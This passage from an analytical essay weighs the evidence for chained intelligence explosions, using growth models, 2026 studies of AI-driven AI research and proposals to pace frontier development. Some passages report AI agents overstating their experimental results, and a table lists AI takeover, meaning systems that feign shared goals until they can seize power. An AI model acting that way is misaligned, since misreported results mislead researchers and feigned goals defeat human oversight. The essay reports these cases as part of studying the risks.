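| 10 | 10 million | 32 years | 10¹⁵ | 9 months |
| Total of all cycles | | Infinite | | About 135 years |

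Wong and Bartlett are right if the population rises by the same number of people in every cycle. The intervals then shrink in proportion to 1, 2¹⁻ᵇ, 3¹⁻ᵇ and so on, and their total is finite only when *b* is above 2. But if the population rises by a constant factor, each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total is finite for any *b* above 1. The factor doesn't have to be ten; doubling in every cycle gives a total of about 390 years.

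A constant growth factor is a more natural assumption in this model than equal steps. When upkeep is negligible, the factor by which the population grows depends only on what share of the interval has passed. With *b* = 1.2, the population grows tenfold in the first 37 percent of the interval. So if innovations keep arriving at the same point in the cycle, the population grows by the same factor each time. Equal steps would require each innovation to arrive earlier in its cycle than the last. The reassuring half of Wong and Bartlett's claim therefore depends on an unlikely case, unless the innovations also change the coefficients enough to stop the intervals shrinking.

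They do describe a way out, "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation that understood its situation could stop pursuing unlimited growth and aim for stability. Their examples of such a change include the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the fall in the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. They acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis as a whole.

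In a published comment, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) objected that what holds for cities need not hold for civilisations. They treat the abandonment of Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá, which Wong and Bartlett had mentioned, as local collapses after which neighbouring societies took over the people's knowledge and resources. Human civilisation as a whole has never collapsed. The exponents vary even for cities. In India, crime rises more slowly than a city's population, with an exponent of about 0.87, while in the United States it rises faster.

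Jackson and Criado-Perez also argue that societies can learn. Those at an earlier stage of growth can watch what happens to those ahead of them, as countries did after the Chernobyl disaster, and governments may get better at regulating growth, perhaps with the help of AI. Learning from others works less well in Wong and Bartlett's case, because a single connected civilisation has nobody ahead of it to watch. But the objection about evidence still holds, because an exponent for a few hundred cities that trade with one another is a weak basis for predicting the fate of a planet that has no trading partners.

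### Accelerating populations and stock markets

Another group of models starts from historical data for the whole world. In the most famous prediction of this kind, von Foerster predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now arrived. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke because it was his birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

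Population growth peaked around 1970, but the total population stayed close to the formula's predictions until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. After that the predictions became absurd, with the population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed the population would become infinite and expected social, biological or ecological limits to prevent it.

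Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, extended the approach to world output and six stock market indices. They found all had grown faster than exponentially, and put the asymptote at 2052, give or take ten years. Because real systems have friction and finite size, they expected growth to slow down shortly before that date, and took the fall in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the change of regime had begun.

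In their curve, unlike the earlier ones, the population swings above and below the accelerating trend, and the swings get shorter as the asymptote approaches. Each peak is about 2.8 times as close to the asymptote as the previous one. The ups and downs are distinct, but a single formula generates all of them, so none is a break in the trend.

The agreement between the series is less impressive than it looks. The world output series used De Long's figures, which rest partly on population estimates, so it was bound to resemble the population series. Without the swings, the fits gave later dates, 2078 for population and 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares. It is also hard to say what would count against the theory if growth above the trend supports it and growth below the trend shows that the transition has started.

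Johansen and Sornette extrapolated their curve for the Dow to 100,000 points in 2026, though they advised taking this with a "hand-full of salt". The index closed at 50,935 on 1 December 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Its record, set in August, was 54,349, according to Morningstar's *DJIA Falls 0.36% to 52297.09* (2026). So during an AI boom, the index reached little more than half the predicted level.

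The two physicists' view of innovation is closer to the claim about AI than the urban researchers' view is. They argue that no new technology of the familiar kind can avert the asymptote, because innovation is part of what drives the acceleration ("in fact it feeds it"). Their equations also show how two feedbacks that are each too weak to produce an asymptote can produce one together. Suppose that knowledge *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*p* *K*^*q*, where *K* is the stock of capital, and that better knowledge also speeds up the accumulation of capital. Knowledge growing on its own reaches an asymptote only if *p* is above 1, but when capital grows alongside it, *p* + *q* above 1 is enough.

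They also mention a second singularity. If people began to colonise other planets, growth might accelerate again after a period of consolidation and approach a new asymptote, "probably centuries in the future". That interval is no shorter than the one between the Industrial Revolution and 2052, so this second singularity would not be part of an accelerating chain.

In a note added before publication, Johansen and Sornette cite a study by Laurent Nottale and two colleagues that lists fourteen main economic crises of Western civilisation, from 6500 BC to 1975. The first two gaps between crises are 3,500 and 2,100 years, and the last two are 55 and 40 years. Nottale's team fitted a rule in which the time left before a final date around 2080 is divided by 1.32 from each crisis to the next. By that rule, the next crises should have come in about 2000 and 2020. Those dates could match the collapse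 of the dot-com bubble and the pandemic, but a rough match is easy to find among so many crises, and this one leaves out the financial crisis of 2008.

### Lists of milestones

Choosing the events is an even bigger problem in Big History, where some writers list turning points from the birth of the galaxy to the present. Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis published lists of "canonical milestones" between 2003 and 2005, and Alexander Panov published a similar list of "phase transitions". The entries include the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion of animal species and the emergence of democracy.

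*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* fits curves to these lists. For the canonical milestones, the gap between successive events is about half the time remaining until 2029. The gap was almost a thousand years around AD 29 and about a century by 1829. Panov's list gives nearly the same curve, but with an asymptote in 2027. By December 2026, events as important as the emergence of democracy should have been arriving about once a year on the first curve and at least twice a year on the second.

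Much of this pattern could come from people remembering recent events better than older ones. Suppose a historian picks three events from the last hundred years, three from the nine hundred before that, three from the nine thousand before that, and so on. The gaps will shrink towards the present, and the fitted curve will have an asymptote close to the date of the list, even if nothing ever accelerated. A scholar who did the same in 1500 would have found an asymptote close to 1500. Comparing several authors' lists doesn't solve this, since the authors share this bias. A fair test would need a definition of "milestone" that applies equally well to the year 1000 and the year 2000.

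The paper also offers a mechanism by which earlier milestones cause later ones. New things arise by combining existing things, so every addition increases the number of possible combinations. In the model that fits the canonical milestones, each milestone makes the next arrive about 1.67 times as fast, which cuts the wait by 40 percent. This is much closer to a chain than the urban model, because each innovation speeds up the next instead of postponing a crisis.

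However, the asymptote appears only when the model treats time and the number of milestones as continuous. If the model advances in fixed steps, the number of milestones is finite at every date, for the same reason that Ord's theorem requires generation times to shrink. The paper therefore warns against using the fitted values for long-term predictions. It also criticises Andrey Korotayev, a prominent researcher in this field, and his co-author for treating the population curve and the milestone curve as products of one process. The hyperbola describes the number of people in the first curve and the rate of events in the second, so the similar dates, 2026, 2027 and 2029, are not three measurements of the same thing.

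### When combining inventions leads to an explosion

Combining earlier inventions into new ones doesn't always lead to an explosion, because old inventions fall out of use. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) worked out when it does. Their model depends mainly on *k*, the number of earlier inventions that go into a new one, and on how quickly inventions become obsolete as newer ones accumulate.

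If obsolescence is gradual, so that even very old inventions keep some chance of being useful, the number of inventions *N* grows at a rate proportional to *N* raised to the power *k*(1 − *g*), where *k* is the number of inventions combined at a time and *g* measures how fast inventions age. Growth has an asymptote if that power is above 1. With no ageing, combining inventions in pairs is enough to produce one. If *g* is 0.5, pairs give only exponential growth, and an asymptote requires combinations of three or more.

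Growth is only linear if old inventions drop out almost completely. Suppose that only the latest 10,000 remain useful. They form about 50 million pairs, however many inventions came before them. If a fixed share of those pairs leads to something new each year, inventions arrive at a constant rate. Solé and colleagues compare the growing mass of forgotten technology to a black hole, since nothing in it can contribute to new inventions.

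Early in its history, a technology with this kind of ageing looks like one heading for an asymptote, because nothing is old enough to have been forgotten. Past acceleration therefore can't show which kind of ageing applies. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* reports that the number of American patents has grown exponentially since the nineteenth century, at a slower rate after about 1860 than before. The number of distinct technology categories grew only linearly until 1980, and neither record is heading for an asymptote.

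AI might change how inventions age. A human engineer rarely knows the abandoned designs of a century ago, but a system trained on the whole technical record could use them as easily as last year's. If that made old inventions useful again, linear or exponential growth could give way to something faster. This would be a real break in the trend, with an identifiable cause, but it could happen only once because there would be no second stock of forgotten inventions to recover.

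## How far AI already speeds up AI research

In 2026, researchers began to measure directly how much AI contributes to AI research. They found that AI systems now do much of the engineering, and can choose experiments as well as strong human experts when the goal is clear and easy to score. The systems are much worse at inventing methods and at open-ended questions, where someone has to decide what would count as an answer.

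### Choosing experiments

Research taste includes choosing problems, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments on a single AI chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

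Jaffe and Sherburn score each model by its *compute multiplier*. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for a human expert's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03.

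Jaffe and Sherburn found that progress in the leading models accelerated by one measure but not by another. The models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, which looks like the kind of break in the trend that would begin an explosion. In their comparison of final results, regardless of how much chip time the models used, scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

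The two measures can diverge because late improvements take so much chip time. Suppose, for illustration, that the best expert finishes with a score of 1, and each doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to anyone's score. A model that improves from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles its efficiency two and a half times, and improving from 0.5 to 1 doubles it five more times. So if final scores double at a steady pace, efficiency can double faster and faster. This effect could explain at least part of the break. A singularity should show up in more than one measure, and so far the break has appeared in only one.

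The tasks also suit AI because every proposal gets a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could have been due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, real research rarely has such a clear measure of progress. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

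None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The models tuned known recipes, combined published methods or occasionally modified one. But the human experts didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to do so.

Invention matters especially for a chain, since a second surge after a plateau would probably need a new approach.

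### Inventing methods and answering open questions

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It tested whether AI models could find a training method as good as a recent human invention to which they had not been exposed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

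Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had several models work as researchers without internet access. The stronger models chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones.

Open-ended research is harder to test because it has no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They then asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments and access to the web.

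The agent did all the engineering without help, but Kirgis and colleagues gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Its early ideas were close to their own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

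Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might do better. But Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, so skill at improving a score doesn't automatically carry over to research that has no score to improve.

Deciding which projects deserve attention may be harder still. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers judging which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with those judgements 77 percent of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton found in *TASTE* (2026) that the best AI model agreed 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent on average, and would reach 60 percent on 92 pairs about one time in thirty. When Sarah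 Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

### What the laboratories report

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, AI agents worked fewer hours in total than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

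More labour doesn't necessarily produce a proportional increase in progress. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power, which could also explain the increase. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, though overall progress would probably increase less than these figures.

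AI has also begun to train other AI. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had done some of the later training of a smaller model, Luna. Kirgis and colleagues report that this saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks, and according to The Decoder, Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt. This is a step towards automated research, but Good's argument requires a machine to design something better than itself, and Luna is smaller than Sol. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

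In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also said AI wrote most of its production code. This seems to conflict with the first finding, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate.

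In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, writes that Kavukcuoglu also credited it with the faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the self-improvement runs by itself.

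Both statements could be true. AI might have become more useful between October and late November, or it might contribute a lot even though the laboratory's overall pace has barely changed, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, since the models belong to one family and differ mainly in how they trade speed for depth. A rise in Google's capability index above its old trend would be much better evidence.

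Anthropic sounded more confident than Google DeepMind did in October. In June, Anthropic said that full self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its successor without human help, had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, but not the major changes themselves, and people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. In OpenAI's account, people still set the priorities, but the two accounts are hard to compare because the companies may be counting different decisions.

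In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in AI capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. This makes a software explosion more plausible, because it suggests that AI can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs. But it doesn't show that AI found the better algorithms, since people were making software more efficient long before AI could help them.

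Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. For example, when new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model in August, the number of chips OpenAI used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

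### Sudden leaps in test scores

Some test results from 2026 look much more like an intelligence explosion than the laboratories' own accounts do. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

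Test scores can leap like this even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose every task takes 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the task, and the error rate halves every two months.

| Month | Chance of a mistake at each step | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40% | Under 0.01% |
| March | 20% | 1% |
| May | 10% | 12% |
| July | 5% | 36% |
| September | 2.5% | 60% |
| November | 1.25% | 78% |
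| Following January | 0.6% | 88% |

The mistakes decline at the same percentage rate throughout, yet the score is almost flat at first, rises from 12 to 60 percent in four months and then slows as it nears 100. The score starts out flat because a model can become much more reliable and still fail almost every task, and it slows near the end because hardly any tasks are left to gain. A leap on one test therefore can't show that AI improved unsteadily in 2026, though it may have.

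Scores can also jump without any change to the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of an ARC test rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually dropped older actions from its memory. The higher score came from a setup that kept the reasoning and condensed the older material.

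The size of a leap also depends on what it is compared with. On a general index of AI ability, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points, 23 more than the company's previous model outside its smaller, cheaper Flash line. But the new model was only 12 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it didn't raise the best score.

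### Growth in chips

Sales of AI chips show no sign yet that AI is speeding up their design or production. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still extremely fast, and AI may be contributing to it despite the slowdown. Chip sales depend on design, factories, memory chips and customers' budgets, and a rush of new buyers can raise growth for a year or two without any feedback loop. But if AI were already driving chip production, growth should be speeding up.

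AI helps with parts of chip design. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips. Another system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose changes to programs, then tests them automatically. Novikov and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip by removing unnecessary bits. It also made an important calculation in the training of Gemini models 23 percent faster, but total training time fell by just 1 percent because that calculation was only part of the work.

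A better circuit doesn't shorten the wait for a factory to make the chip, either.

### Evidence about a first explosion and a second

The 2026 experiments can already change estimates of a first intelligence explosion. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August. In 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent, better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

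They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that the skills they didn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. The results from TASTE and the two rejected papers give little reason to believe those skills will keep pace. It also assumes that what works on one chip, with quick and reliable scores, works equally well in research on the largest models.

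Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to the economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that the software loop was still too weak to sustain itself. When they added better choice of experiments, the loop could sustain itself for most plausible values of one uncertain input. But this requires that AI direct all the experiments and that no research money go to people. If people still received a third of the budget, the loop would fail completely once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The most favourable result therefore depends on full automation, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they have not reached.

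Researchers were divided before any of these experiments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half of those who answered thought the argument was at least about as likely as not to be broadly right. The question covered only one acceleration, so the survey didn't measure how many of them would expect another after it.

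The experiments also don't show whether one intelligence explosion would set off another. TasteVal's 2026 results could be the same whether a software explosion later led to a second one in hardware or stalled.

Hardware would provide better evidence about a second explosion. If AI did most of the work of developing a new chip and the time between chip generations fell from years to months, that would be a direct sign that progress in software could speed up a slower feedback loop. Shadow evaluations of unpublished research in chip manufacturing or robotics could give an earlier indication, since they would test whether AI can do useful research outside its own field.

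## Many disruptive events without further explosions

A single intelligence explosion could cause a long series of upheavals even if no second one followed. If research became ten times as fast and stayed that fast, new weapons, new forms of political power and unsettling discoveries would all arrive sooner, and people living through them might well feel that each one was setting off the next. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe such a period in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

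### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If politics had sped up equally, the Second World War would have lasted about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different and much riskier course.

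MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about uneven acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people sleep, learn and argue at their old speed. They compare it to a century with all the technological change of the last one, in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If every process in society sped up tenfold instead, history would take the same course in less time.

Many institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in 15 days as it now does in five months.

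Research would also speed up unevenly. Extra thinking helps most in mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug trials.

### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenges" to mean developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle them.

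| Challenge | An example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems pretend to share human goals until they can seize power |
| Destructive technologies | One deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | Robot soldiers obey a dictator whom human soldiers would have deserted |
| Lock-in of values | A regime stores its values in AI systems whose loyalty never wavers |
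| AI agents and digital minds | If every copy of an AI had a vote, the AI that copied itself fastest would win elections |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources and dominates the others without a war |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety grow fastest, so others relax their own rules |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can recruit the equivalent of an army of lobbyists for a false claim |
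| Abundance | Average incomes more than double, but a few people could keep most of the gains |
| Unknown unknowns | A new idea overturns people's plans for dealing with everything else |

Some of these developments could cause others. If one country were close to building a defence that could stop every incoming missile, its rivals might attack before the defence was ready. A leader who seized power with robot soldiers could use the same technology to keep a regime in place for centuries. These events form a chain in the everyday sense, but none requires the growth rate to change a second time.

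The timing would also differ from that of a chain of singularities. Suppose a challenge of this size normally arises every 20 years. If technology moves ten times as fast, one arises every two years. The interval then stays at two years for as long as the new pace lasts, whereas in an accelerating chain it would keep shrinking. Several such challenges in one decade would therefore be poor evidence of a chain.

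### One acceleration is enough

The argument for a century in a decade has roughly five premises:

1. The amount of research that AI can do grows much faster than the amount people can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the difference at 25-fold a year or more, against about 4 percent.
2. AI's research effort matches that of people, probably within two decades, and then keeps growing.
3. The extra research makes technology advance much faster, even though ideas get harder to find and some experiments can't be rushed.
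4. Faster technology brings more grand challenges per decade.
5. People and institutions don't speed up enough to keep pace.

These premises require one sustained acceleration, but they don't require the software feedback loop to sustain itself. In the paper's cautious scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and no such loop starts. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade. By the paper's calculation, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, but the growth in the cautious scenario is still about a thousand times greater.

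The third premise is the weakest. The allowance for physical obstacles is a guess and might need to be much larger. If thinking is as poor a substitute for equipment in research as it seems to be in manufacturing, even unlimited thinking might raise research effort only about 20-fold, far less than the 600-fold increase the argument requires.

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine barely improved. This may rescue the claim that a century of progress could happen in a decade, but it changes which challenges to expect. A hundred years of progress in mathematics wouldn't put a mine on the Moon, but it could weaken the codes that protect bank accounts and military secrets.

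### The normal-technology objection

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against sudden upheaval. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products, and adoption by people and companies. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a leap in what AI can do in the laboratory needn't produce a leap in the economy.

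Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after the first power stations, because large gains came only after owners redesigned whole buildings and reorganised the work. They expect AI adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, because regulators and users want evidence that a system is safe.

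They have since clarified that "normal" doesn't mean minor or predictable. In late 2025 they wrote an essay with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger general AI arrived, and that such AI would not be normal if people built and deployed it soon. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether such AI is close and how fast people would start using it.

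Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks much of the wider disagreement about AI risk has the same source. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect human-level AI soon but expect it to transform the physical world slowly. To reveal this difference, she proposes a question. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by 2028, how many years of progress at the old pace would those fields then make in each calendar year? Two people who agree about when human-level AI will arrive could answer "two" and "a hundred".

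Slow adoption could also slow AI itself. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) quotes the writer Tom Reed's argument that in most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. The post models AI research with two kinds of judgement. The first is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can check fairly quickly. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful system, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the model predicts AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task in June 2027. If the second kind of judgement improves only a sixth as fast, the predicted date is February 2029. This 20-month delay would matter a lot to anyone preparing for such AI, but it is much shorter than the decades electricity took to spread.

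The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the argument itself assumes institutions are slow. If hospitals took thirty years to adopt AI, people would wait longer for its benefits, but a new weapon would be more dangerous if regulators took that long to respond to it. People can misuse a technology before the whole economy has adopted it.

The objection is strong against some items on the list, such as shared abundance, which depends on millions of firms and households changing what they do. It is weaker against others, such as a coup with automated weapons, which might depend on a few dozen people. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use AI too, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Events in late 2026 gave an early, small-scale test of that idea.

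### Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

Much of the cryptography on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

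The companies made their discoveries over the previous few months and promptly told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised an immediate move to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer standards that rely on different mathematics. According to Anthropic, the government was referring to these discoveries. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

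The discoveries count as a cause of the switch under the counterfactual test, since it would have happened much later without them. But AI brought forward a change that was already coming. Cryptographers had designed the new standards to resist a different threat, quantum computers. Without that work, no tested replacement would have been ready when AI found the weaknesses.

The two discoveries seem to have had a shared cause, since both companies had built models good enough at mathematics to make them. Nothing suggests that one discovery led to the other.

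Better AI led to two discoveries, which led to a government warning and an earlier switch of standards. None of these steps sped up AI progress. If anything, the discoveries may have slowed it slightly, because both companies tightened security around their strongest models and added safeguards against developing new attacks on cryptography. A chain of explosions is less likely when an event leads people to restrict the AI that caused it.

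The case supports both sides of the normal-technology debate. Adoption was slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since even two of the world's most capable technology companies need months to replace their cryptography. But finding the weaknesses took mostly thought, while replacing the old standards means changing working systems one after another. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about this kind of gap between discovery and repair, which would be far more serious if an attacker had found the weaknesses first.

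### Whether people could interrupt the sequence

If each upheaval caused the next, people could stop the later ones by containing any one of them. But if faster AI progress causes them all, containing one won't stop the others, and the only general remedy is to slow that progress.

Two companies took steps in that direction in 2026. In August OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

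Then Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic, the company he runs, was postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and been about to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a sham.

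Even an entirely genuine delay may achieve little. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A six-week delay can set the company back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Staff keep running experiments, improving existing models and finding better training methods, all of which the delayed model can use. The company loses just the help the new model would have given during those six weeks. In a simplified example, if research goes 6 percent more slowly without that help, the company falls about two and a half days behind over the 42 days.

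Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same weakness in a broader plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree not to pretrain models beyond a certain level until they can better understand and monitor AI. Larsen et al. support the idea but warn that unused improvements would pile up, so a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into an AI that can do all of a company's AI research.

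A pause could therefore produce a plateau followed by a surge, which would look much like two explosions on a graph. If the surge only brought AI to where it would have been without the pause, it wouldn't be a second singularity.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The table gives estimates for both waiting periods and for a cap on computing power.

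| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
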